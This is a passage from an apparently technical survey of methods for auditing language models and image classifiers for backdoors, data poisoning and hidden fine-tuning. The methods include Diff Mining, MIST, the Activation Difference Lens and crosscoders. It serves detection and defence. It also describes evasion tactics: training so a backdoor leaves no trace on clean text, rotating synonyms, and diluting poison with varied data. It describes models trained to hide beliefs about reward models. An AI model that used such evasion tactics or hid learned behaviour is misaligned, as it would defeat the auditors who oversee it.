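3. Give both models the prompt and the teacher's continuation, and calculate the divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position in the continuation.
4. Average the results for each task and keep the three tasks with the highest averages.

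The teacher generates the continuation used for both models because their probabilities must be compared on identical text. If each model generated its own, the texts would soon differ, and so would the probabilities, even if the models were very similar.

The poisoned task ranked in the top three for 73 of 108 poisoned students based on Llama 3.1, including 49 of the 53 in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. The method does not require the full list of probabilities, which many online services withhold. With only the five most likely tokens and the combined probability of all the others, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for 76 students. Comparing the models' final-layer activations instead found it for only 25.

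However, the poisoned task had the highest divergence for only 12 students. For the others, one of two harmless tasks ranked first. One of these was in every student's training data, and the other was not but also ranked in the top three for eight clean students. A high divergence therefore shows where the student has changed most, which may not be where it has a backdoor.

The result also depends on the student's other training. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned students with 40 or 100 harmless tasks instead of 20, the poisoned task dropped out of the top three for most of them. When the harmless data consisted of general chat, the poisoned task was in the top three for all 12.

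### Checking the training examples

An auditor who has the student's training data doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the poisoned examples usually contain it. But the auditor still has to find those examples, and high loss doesn't reliably identify them. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a test on data that taught a language model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the training examples with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned ones, about the same as deleting half the examples at random. The proposed explanation is that the teacher could already refuse requests, so the poisoned examples were easy to learn.

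How an example's loss changes during training is more informative. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues recorded a loss curve for every example. The curves for clean and poisoned examples overlapped heavily, but the two groups separated when the researchers converted the later part of each curve into frequencies, as is done when analysing sound. The method detected at least 95.52% of poisoned examples in every test and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones. An auditor would have to repeat the training to record the curves.

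Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compare the training examples with a small set of trusted ones. Their method uses activations instead of losses and works on image classifiers:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data. Record the activations h of one late layer for each training example, and do the same for about 30 trusted examples per category.
2. For each training example, find the mixture of trusted examples with the same label that comes closest to its activations.
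3. Subtract this mixture from the example's activations. The remainder is the residual.
4. In each category, look for a shift that many residuals share. Continue only with categories whose shift is far stronger than is typical.
5. In those categories, flag each example whose residual extends unusually far in the direction of the shared shift, compared with the residuals of the trusted examples.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

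$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert^2, \qquad r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

where the hⱼ are the activations of the trusted examples. The weights αⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and λ discourages the method from relying on only a few trusted examples.

Using a separate mixture for each example helps separate the trigger's effect from ordinary variation. Suppose two trusted examples have activations (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and a trigger adds 2 to the third number. Two poisoned examples might then have activations (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2). With λ set to zero, the closest mixtures are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), so both residuals are (0, 0, 2), which is the trigger's effect alone. Subtracting the average trusted example, (2, 2, 0), from both would instead leave (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 2), where ordinary variation partly hides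 the trigger's effect.

Yang and colleagues tested up to twelve attacks on each of three image datasets. On average, the method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. When the original data was clean, it flagged nothing. Without the check for an unusually strong shift in a category, the method wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean examples. When it judged examples by the size of their residuals instead of the direction, it found only 16% to 70% of the poisoned ones.

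Even with a false positive rate below 2%, most of the flagged examples can be clean. In one test, 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned. The method found all 500 but also flagged 1.12% of the other 49,500, which is about 554 clean images. This matters little if the auditor only wants to delete suspicious examples and train again. After Yang and colleagues did this, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets, compared with 60% to 94% when they deleted the same number of examples at random.

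The retrained model could also serve as the clean reference for measuring loss gaps, with the flagged examples as test inputs. If the suspect student gives many of them a label that the retrained model does not, the auditor has probably found inputs that activate the backdoor. The method needs trusted, labelled examples of every category, and it assumes that the backdoor has a single target category.

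### Sensitivity to adversarial inputs

An older approach compares how easily adversarial inputs fool different models. These are ordinary inputs with a small change, often invisible to people, calculated to make a model give the wrong answer. *Attack To Defend* (Fares and Nandakumar, 2024) proposed using them to find poisoned image classifiers. The idea was that a backdoor makes a model easier to fool, and adversarial inputs can exploit the same weakness.

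The auditor trains a reference model on a small clean dataset and makes adversarial inputs just strong enough to fool it almost every time. The auditor then gives the suspect model both the original and the altered images. The suspect's sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where A_clean is its accuracy on the original images and A_adv its accuracy on the altered ones. If accuracy falls from 90% to 27%, the sensitivity is 0.70. If it falls only to 54%, the sensitivity is 0.40. Fares and Nandakumar found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked, and the method needs only the suspect's answers. It classified between 86.6% and 100% of models correctly, depending on the attack and which of three standard image datasets they used.

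These results may be too optimistic for an audit. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms, which an auditor without labelled models could not do. They also poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training data, far more than many attacks need.

These tests used an unrelated model as the reference, and the student's own teacher would probably work poorly in that role. A clean student shares many of its teacher's weights, so inputs that fool the teacher are likely to fool the student too. The student's sensitivity would then be high whether or not it had a backdoor.

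### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method of looking for traces of a language model's fine-tuning in its logits on ordinary text. For example, a model trained on documents about cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in a sentence about the weather. The auditor doesn't need to know what the fine-tuning was about.

1. Take N ordinary texts, such as random web pages, and run both models on the first T tokens of each.
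2. At every position, subtract the teacher's logit for each token v in the vocabulary from the student's:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell^{S}_v(x) - \ell^{T}_v(x)$$

3. List the K tokens with the largest increases at that position.
4. Count how many of these lists each token appears in, and rank the tokens by this count.

Here x is the text up to that position. Kocher and colleagues recommend N = 1,000, T = 30 and K = 100, which gives 30,000 lists of 100 tokens each. The two models must share a tokenizer, but the auditor needs only their logits.

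The count favours tokens that rise consistently over those that rise a lot in one place. Suppose K is 2 and the largest increases at three positions are:

| Text so far | Largest increase | Second-largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| The weather in | Paris, +1.5 | cake, +1.2 |
| She opened the | oven, +1.4 | cake, +1.1 |
| Profits rose by | ten, +1.0 | cake, +0.9 |

"Cake" never has the largest increase, but it comes first in the final ranking because it is on all three lists.

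Logits can reveal changes too small to show up in the student's answers. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, its logit rises by about 2.3 relative to the other tokens. The student will still almost never produce the token, so an auditor who reads only its answers will not notice the change.

#### Results with unrelated training data

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which derives a list of tokens from the average difference in the models' activations. They used versions of a small language model that had learned false facts about baking cakes from a set of documents. To make the training harder to detect, they mixed these documents with up to twice as much unrelated text.

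At every ratio, a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens related to cakes. An auditing agent also described the training more accurately when it had Diff Mining's list. Kocher and colleagues attribute this advantage to Diff Mining's ability to use small changes in the scores of unlikely tokens, whereas the Activation Difference Lens needs a stronger signal.

In many cases, training on the unrelated text increased the scores of pornographic words, perhaps because the web text contained them or because the further training weakened the original model's tendency to avoid them. An auditor could easily mistake these words for a sign of tampering.

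#### Finding hidden biases

A harder test used a model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They had then trained it to hide these beliefs. In a single pass over ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52. Some examples are:

| Token | Share of lists containing it | Hidden belief |
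|---|---|---|
| Kotlin (a programming language) | 14.9% | Reward models penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code |
| chocolate | 12.5% | Reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| aluminum | 12.0% | Reward models prefer answers that give the atomic numbers of elements |
| decimal | 10.8% | Reward models prefer numbers with a decimal place |

The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random token would appear on fewer than 0.1% of the lists. The most common token was "AI", which appeared on about 60% of them because all the beliefs are about AI.

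The choice of text affects which beliefs the method finds. On multilingual text, it found words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. On school mathematics problems, it found the word "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

However, finding a related token is easier than discovering the belief. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs to compare with the tokens. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know that something about chocolate had changed, but would have to question the model to learn what. The ranking also included digits and common words such as "for" and "in", which were uninformative.

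If the fine-tuning covered several subjects, the auditor can group tokens whose logits tend to rise at the same positions. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code, this produced one group of mostly baking words and another of mostly coding words.

Diff Mining can detect only backdoors that affect the logits on clean text (text without the trigger). In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, it ranked a word from the hidden behaviour first or second for several ordinary backdoors, but missed such words when the attacker had trained the student to leave no trace of the backdoor on clean text.

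### Amplifying the difference

The same logit differences can make a rare behaviour appear more often in the student's answers. Goodfire's *model diff amplification*, published in 2025, replaces the student's logits at each step with

$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^{S} + a\,(\ell^{S} - \ell^{T})$$

and chooses the next token from the result. The number a sets the strength of the amplification. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the logit of the harmful one is 6 below the other's in the teacher and 4 below it in the student. The student then chooses the harmful token 1.8% of the time. With a = 3, the harmful token's logit is −4 + 3 × 2 = 2 above the other's, and the model chooses it 88% of the time.

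This lets the auditor read whole answers instead of guessing from a list of tokens. But Kocher and colleagues point out that the amplification needed to bring out a very unlikely token may also make the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this because it doesn't generate text. The amplified answers also exaggerate harmless changes, so the auditor has to check whether the unamplified student ever behaves the same way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes another auditing method that amplifies logit differences.

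### When only the answers are visible

If a student is available only through a service that returns final answers, the auditor can't calculate losses, divergences or logit differences directly. The simplest remaining measure is how often the student and the reference disagree. For a classifier, the most useful test inputs are those for which the reference gives its top two labels almost equal probability. A tiny change in the weights may change the label of a photograph that the reference labels "stop" with 51% probability, but probably won't if the probability is 98%. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes these borderline answers, so the test is better for checking that a deployed student is still the version the auditor approved than for distinguishing tampering from legitimate fine-tuning.

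A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor can repeat a prompt to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of the student's answers, the auditor needs about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Rarer behaviours require proportionally more.

Sun and colleagues use sampled answers in the second stage of their method, after the divergence has narrowed the search to three tasks. They collect 90 answers per task from each model and look for a word or phrase that occurs in at least 60% of the student's answers and none of the teacher's. It must also contain a word that does not appear in the task, so that a student is not flagged for repeating the prompt. The complete method named the right task for 45 of the 53 successful attacks. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean students, which had picked up the phrase "make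 sure" from harmless training data.

The second stage needs the teacher's answers to avoid false alarms. When Sun and colleagues tested this stage by itself on 430 combinations of a clean student and a task, it raised no false alarms with the teacher's answers and 96 without them. However, comparing the student's answers with the teacher's can also hide an attack. The method missed two of three successful attacks that inserted the word "Birds" into verses, because the teacher sometimes wrote about birds too.

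An auditor who has only the answers cannot run the first stage, which needs probabilities. When Sun and colleagues searched the answers for all 141 tasks instead of three, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean students and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Each extra task gives a harmless phrase another chance to look suspicious. The auditor therefore needs another way to choose a few tasks to search, such as knowing which ones an attacker would gain from influencing.

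An attacker can also vary the wording. In one test, the attacker alternated between five names for the same thing, so no single name appeared often enough to reach the 60% threshold. A language model that reads both sets of answers might recognise the names as synonyms. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this kind of comparison performed about as well as a method that analyses text with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features. The language model also tended to describe more abstract differences in behaviour.

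## Comparing internal representations

A model computes its outputs from a much larger set of internal activations, so different activations can give the same outputs. The 10-category ResNet-18 student, for example, computes its 10 logits from 512 features. If one logit is the sum of two features, activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give a logit of 3. An auditor would need to compare activations as well as outputs to distinguish a teacher with the first pair from a student with the second. The student's features can change in at least 502 (512 − 10) independent directions without affecting any output.

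Tampering may change a model's internal representations of ordinary inputs, because the layers that recognise a trigger also process those inputs. For example, training a sign classifier to detect a sticker may slightly change its activations for a stop sign without one, even though it still labels the sign "stop".

Tampering may leave no trace in the student's activations on clean inputs. A unit that responds only to the trigger stays inactive without it, and an architectural backdoor can leave every activation unchanged until the trigger appears. When Sun and colleagues searched for poisoned tasks, final-layer activations were also a worse guide than output probabilities. In a language model, almost any change in the final layer's activations also changes the logits, because there are a few thousand activations and often more than 100,000 logits. But earlier layers can hold information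 that never reaches the logits because later layers discard it.

### Why the models must share an origin

An auditor can subtract a teacher's activations from a student's, unit by unit, because fine-tuning usually preserves the order of the units. As with weights, this doesn't work for models trained separately. Two such models might have activations of (3.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 3.0) for the same photograph just because their units are in a different order.

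Independently trained models differ in more than the order of their units, because each can spread a concept over many units in its own way. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the activations of individual units vary substantially between training runs, even when the architecture, data and accuracy are the same.

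One solution is to compare a summary that ignores the order of the units, such as a histogram of the layer's values. The histogram is the same for (3.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 3.0). Some other similarity measures can compare layers of different widths, which is useful mainly for distilled students.

### Comparing histograms with MIST

In May 2026, Pasini and colleagues introduced MIST (Model Incremental Spectra Tracking), which uses histograms to check updates to an image classifier. They assume that the owner trained the original model on trusted data and later fine-tuned it on new data that may be poisoned. MIST simulates benign updates to estimate how much the histograms normally change. It needs clean test images but no examples of the trigger.

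The auditor first builds a baseline:

1. Split the trusted training data into two equal halves. Train a model from scratch on one half, then fine-tune it on the other.
2. Run the model from before the fine-tuning and the model from after it on the same clean test images. For each model, group the images by the class it predicts.
3. For each image, record the pre-activations of the last convolutional layer, and scale them to lie between −1 and 1. Pre-activations are a layer's values before its activation function, which in ResNet-18 replaces negative values with zero.
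4. For each model and class, count how many values fall into each of B bins, and divide by the total number of values. The result is a histogram whose entries add up to 1.
5. For each class, calculate the distance between the histograms from before and after the fine-tuning.
6. Repeat with other splits. Pasini and colleagues used 15, which gives 15 distances for each class.

If the two histograms for class c have entries p_b and q_b in bin b, the distance is

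$$d_c = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} (q_b - p_b)^2}$$

Suppose the shares of values in four bins change from (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10) to (0.19, 0.31, 0.31, 0.19). Each share changes by 0.09, so the distance is √(4 × 0.09²) = 0.18.

To check a real update, the auditor calculates the same distances between the suspect and its trusted predecessor. These form a list x with one entry per class. The auditor then measures how unusual the whole list is with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

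$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the list of average distances in the simulated updates, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the distances, which records how much each distance varies and which ones tend to vary together. If the distances are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of their squared standard scores.

MIST flags the update if D² exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which D² would follow for honest updates if their distances were normally distributed and the auditor knew μ and Σ exactly. Pasini and colleagues set the threshold at the 0.999 quantile, so in theory only one honest update in 1,000 would exceed it.

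#### A two-class example

Suppose a classifier recognises only "stop" and "yield" signs. In the simulated updates, the average distances are 0.10 for "stop" and 0.12 for "yield". Both have a standard deviation of 0.02, and they are uncorrelated. The suspect's distances are 0.18 and 0.13, so

$$D^2 = \left(\frac{0.18 - 0.10}{0.02}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.13 - 0.12}{0.02}\right)^2 = 16 + 0.25 = 16.25$$

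The threshold for two classes is 13.82, so MIST flags the student. Nearly all of the score comes from "stop", so the auditor can look there first.

Correlation between the class distances can change the result considerably. For example, one suspect's distances might be two standard deviations above average for both "stop" and "yield", while another's are two above for "stop" and two below for "yield". If the distances are uncorrelated, both suspects have a D² of 8 and pass. But if honest updates usually raise or lower both distances together, with a correlation of 0.9, the first suspect's D² falls to about 4 and the second's rises to 80.

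D² also rises when a distance is unusually small. A "stop" distance of 0.02 would by itself add 16 to D², the same as a distance of 0.18. An honest update with a very low learning rate could therefore cause a false alarm, as low learning rates did in Khilar's first tests.

#### Results

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 classifiers for four image datasets, using eight attacks. The triggers included a visible patch, faint reflections, slight image warping, and patterns that differed from image to image. They used ten clean models per dataset and ten backdoored models for each attack.

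They then repeated the test with an extra clean update before the one under suspicion, while keeping the baseline from single updates.

| Dataset | Classes | Backdoored models caught, one update | Clean models flagged, one update | Backdoored models caught, extra update | Clean models flagged, extra update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
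| SVHN, house numbers | 10 | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 43 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA, faces | 8 | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

The average accuracy after one update was 0.95. Because it weights clean and backdoored models equally, it is higher than the share of backdoored models caught, which was 286 of 320, or 89%. After a second update, accuracy fell to 0.89 because MIST wrongly flagged six of the 40 clean models, though it caught slightly more of the backdoored ones. Two rounds of clean training had apparently changed the models more than a baseline built from single updates allowed for. Pasini and colleagues suggest rebuilding the baseline whenever new clean data becomes available.

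MIST was least accurate on CelebA, where it missed half of the models whose trigger was a slight warping of the image. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the photographs, which makes both the task and the backdoor harder to learn. The hardest attack to detect overall used a faint wave pattern as its trigger, and MIST detected 30 of the 40 models with that backdoor.

Three older detectors had average accuracies of 0.64 (Neural Cleanse), 0.73 (ABS) and 0.75 (FeatuRE). They examine only the suspect model and try to reconstruct a trigger, while MIST also has a trusted predecessor and its training data. Some of MIST's advantage therefore comes from this extra information.

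#### How well the assumptions fit transfer learning

The owner of a classifier may still have the data used to train its first version, but a company that downloaded its teacher model usually doesn't. Even with the data, building the baseline can take a long time. If training InceptionV3 takes two weeks, 15 simulated updates would take about 30 weeks on the same processors.

MIST also assumes the update keeps the same task. It groups images by predicted class, so the two models need the same classes, but transfer learning often replaces them. An auditor could instead group the images by their true labels and build the baseline by fine-tuning the downloaded teacher 15 times on trusted data for the new task. This approach would avoid training from scratch, but Pasini and colleagues did not test it. Learning a new task changes a model more than an ordinary update does, and the larger change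 might hide a backdoor's effect.

Fifteen simulated updates are too few to estimate the covariance matrix for a classifier with 43 classes. The matrix has 43 × 44 / 2 = 946 separate entries, and the auditor has only 15 × 43 = 645 distances to estimate them from. Fifteen points can vary in at most 14 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 29 of the 43, and the formula for D² would require dividing by zero.

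MIST avoids this with a standard correction, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1 - \delta)\,\Sigma + \delta\, v\, I$$

where v is the average variance of the distances, I is the identity matrix, and the data determines δ, a number between 0 and 1. The correction makes the calculation possible, but in those 29 directions the variance is essentially a guess.

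The theoretical false positive rate of one in 1,000 is also too optimistic. Even with only two classes and normally distributed distances, estimating μ and Σ from 15 updates without shrinkage would raise the rate to about 1.4%. None of the 40 clean models triggered a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%. An auditor can still use D² to rank suspect models, but the threshold's stated error rate is not reliable.

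### The Activation Difference Lens

A histogram can show that a layer has changed, but not what the student has learned. For language models, the Activation Difference Lens can often show this by translating the average change in activations into words. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The auditor needs the weights of both models but not the training data.

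1. Take 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the suspected training, such as web pages.
2. Run both models on the first five tokens of each text, and record the activations of the middle layer at each position.
3. At each position, subtract the teacher's activations from the student's and average the result over all the texts.
4. Convert the five averages into lists of related tokens.
5. Add each average to the student's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

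For position j, the average difference over N texts is

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h^{S}_{j}(x_n) - h^{T}_{j}(x_n) \right)$$

where h^S and h^T are the activations of the student and the teacher on text xₙ.

Averaging activation differences over many texts brings out a small change that is present on every text. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by 0.1 in the same direction every time, while other differences have a size of 1 and point in unrelated directions. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the other differences to about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 but leaves the shift at 0.1, ten times as large as the other differences.

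#### Turning the difference into words

The simpler way to read the average difference is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to the difference. Suppose the difference is (0.3, −0.1), and the output weights are (2, 0) for "cake" and (0, 2) for "rain". Ignoring normalisation, "cake" scores 0.6 and "rain" scores −0.2, so "cake" ranks higher.

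The researchers got better results with Patchscope, which uses the model itself to interpret the difference. They gave the model a prompt containing repeated pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. At the question mark, they replaced the middle layer's activations with a scaled copy of the average difference. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the inserted activations represent. The prompt's wording affects the result, so they used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all of them.

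At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. The relevant tokens included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained to give risky financial advice.

Steering adds a multiple of the average difference to the activations during generation, which produces whole sentences instead of a list. The researchers used the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

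#### Results with an auditing agent

To test whether these clues help an audit, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the student and the teacher. Another language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, and a 4 required some of the details.

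The 33 models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they concealed a word, and one had the preference for cats.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
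| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens results were more useful to the agent than 50 prompts, even when it could not question the models at all. However, they revealed the subject of a student's training better than the details. For example, an auditor might learn that the training concerned baking but not which facts were false.

The lens can also work when an auditor doesn't have the exact teacher. For ten models with false facts, the researchers compared the student with an ancestor of the teacher from before its chat training. The trace was weaker, and the difference between the models now included all of the chat training, but the agent did about as well as with the exact teacher.

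#### Why unrelated training data hides the trace

The trace seems to come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. The researchers tested this by removing the student's shift along the average difference:

$$\tilde{h}^{S} = P\,h^{T} + (I - P)\,h^{S}$$

The matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along δ̄, so the student uses the teacher's activation in that direction and its own in all others. In all three models tested, this made the student worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In two, it also made the student better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting. The third model's activations had moved so far from the teacher's that replacing them in almost any direction did some damage.

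If the constant subject matter causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers tested this by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 web texts greatly reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2, and with twice as much web text, steering revealed almost nothing. Diff Mining did better on similarly mixed data in Kocher and colleagues' tests.

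Adding web text also made some models learn the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model, which lost its trace after the smallest addition. This suggests that hiding the training may sometimes weaken its effect. But models trained to give harmful advice continued to do so after the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations. Their trace weakened but did not disappear, and an agent with the lens still did better than one with 50 prompts and no lens.

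Broad training left much weaker traces. The researchers saw no clear trace of chat training when they compared three chat models with their base versions. They found only a faint trace of training in models adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images.

These findings matter for detecting tampering because poisoned examples are often a small part of a varied dataset. With 1% poison, there are 99 other examples for every poisoned one, compared with at most two web texts per document in the mixing experiment. The original 33 models were also trained narrowly, without a trigger, so the 91% success rate does not measure how well the lens finds backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lens on triggered backdoors. For a model that mentioned whales only when a trigger was present, the logit-lens version ranked its best whale-related word 131st out of 72,558, while Diff Mining ranked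 a whale-related word first.

### Crosscoders

The Activation Difference Lens produces one average per position, so it can blur several changes together. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and it learns a shared dictionary of features, with a separate version of each feature for each model. For a given text, it reconstructs the activations as

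$$h^{T} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d^{T}_j, \qquad h^{S} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d^{S}_j$$

leaving out a constant term for each model. The number f_j is the strength of feature j on that text and is the same for both models. The vectors d^T_j and d^S_j are the teacher's and student's versions of the feature. Training keeps most of the f_j at zero, so that each text uses only a few features.

If a feature's vector is long in the student and close to zero in the teacher, fine-tuning may have introduced it. The auditor can then read the texts on which the feature is strongest, or steer the student with it, to find out what it represents.

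A feature that seems unique to the student may also exist in the teacher. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes of this error in the original crosscoder design, which keeps features sparse by penalising each feature's strength multiplied by the lengths of its vectors.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a small but real contribution. Suppose a feature has strength 1, its vector in the teacher has a true length of 0.1, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length. Keeping the vector adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the penalty, while removing it adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared reconstruction error. Training therefore shrinks the vector to zero, and the feature wrongly appears to be new in the student.

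Latent decoupling occurs when the crosscoder represents the same concept with one feature in the student and a different feature, or a combination of several, in the teacher. The student's feature then appears to have no counterpart in the teacher, even though both models have the concept.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues scale the student's version of a feature to best explain the teacher's activations, then separately scale it to best explain the student's own. They divide the first scaling factor by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the student, and one near 1 suggests that both models have it.

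In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and its chat version, this check showed that at least one of the two errors affected most of the features the original crosscoder had classified as unique to the chat model. A newer design, BatchTopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising length. It largely avoided both errors and found more features that were truly specific to the chat model, including ones for false information and refusing requests.

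Small changes are still easy to miss with BatchTopK. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that a crosscoder's accuracy comes mostly from reconstructing features that occur often in both models. A rare change from narrow fine-tuning contributes little to the total error, so the crosscoder tends to use its limited number of active features on something else.

Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that can differ between the models, and adds a loss for failing to reconstruct the difference itself:

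$$L_{\Delta} = \left\lVert (h^{S} - h^{T}) - \sum_{j \in R} f_j \left( d^{S}_j - d^{T}_j \right) \right\rVert^2$$

where R is the reserved part of the dictionary. Some of the training text consists of answers written by the two models, because differences caused by fine-tuning are more common there than in ordinary web text.

On ten narrowly fine-tuned models, Delta-Crosscoder found features that could be used to strengthen or suppress the trained behaviour. Kassem and colleagues report that it matched the Activation Difference Lens without needing an agent to question the models. But training it took about 200 million tokens, while the lens needs 50,000 to calculate its averages. The extra training is easiest to justify when an auditor suspects several changes and wants to examine them separately.

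These tests did not include triggered backdoors either. A crosscoder can learn only features that are active in its training text, so it will miss a feature that responds only to a trigger if the text never contains that trigger.

An auditor who has a candidate trigger, perhaps from Khilar's weight-based method, can look for its effects. Mahmoud and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to convert both models' activations on triggered prompts into features, then rank the features by how much their average strength differs between the models. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes some features, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on the same prompts without the trigger and investigate the features that shift only when it is present.

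## When the student was distilled or has a different architecture

Subtracting weights or activations works only if the student began as a copy of the teacher. In distillation, the student is instead trained on the teacher's outputs, usually so that a small model that costs less to run can perform the same tasks as a large one. The two models may share no weights and have different numbers of layers.

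### How distillation works

The trainer runs the teacher on a set of inputs and trains the student to give similar outputs. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, write the loss as

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{hard}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{soft}}$$

L_hard is the ordinary loss against the correct labels. L_soft measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls the teacher's influence. L_soft is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is the sum of p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)) over all possible answers v.

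The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label, because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. Trainers often make the wrong answers' small probabilities larger by dividing both models' logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 4, a teacher's 98% for "stop" and 2% for "speed limit" become about 73% and 27%.

For language models, the trainer can make the student match the teacher's logits or internal activations, or fine-tune it on text the teacher generated.

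Suppose a ResNet-18 student learned ten categories from a larger ResNet-50 teacher. The student's output layer has 10 × 512 weights and the teacher's has 10 × 2,048, so one can't be subtracted from the other. There is also no rule for pairing the student's 18 layers with the teacher's 50. If the architectures match but the student started from its own random weights, subtraction is as meaningless as it is for any two separately trained models.

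Many distilled students, however, start from an existing pre-trained model rather than from random weights. An auditor who has that starting model can subtract its weights and activations from the student's as before. The auditor should therefore ask which model supplied the outputs and which supplied the starting weights.

### Comparing similarity structures

If the student and teacher don't share a starting model, the auditor can still compare their outputs on the same inputs, for example by measuring the divergence between them, as long as both models have the same categories or vocabulary. Comparing their internal representations requires a measure that doesn't depend on matching individual units across the two models.

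Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, looks at which inputs have similar activations in each model. If two photographs are close together in the teacher, they should also be close together in a student that represents them in the same way. The linear version is

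$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

X has one row for each input and one column for each unit in the teacher's layer. Y has the same layout for the student's layer, with the inputs in the same order. Before the calculation, the auditor subtracts each column's average from its entries. The result is between 0 and 1. Reordering the units, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change it. The two layers can have different widths.

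Suppose a teacher has two units, one for the type of sign and one for the time of day. Student A has one unit and student B has three.

| Photograph | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, day | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0, −2) |
| Stop sign, night | (1, −1) | 1 | (−2, 0, −2) |
| Yield sign, day | (−1, 1) | −1 | (2, 0, 2) |
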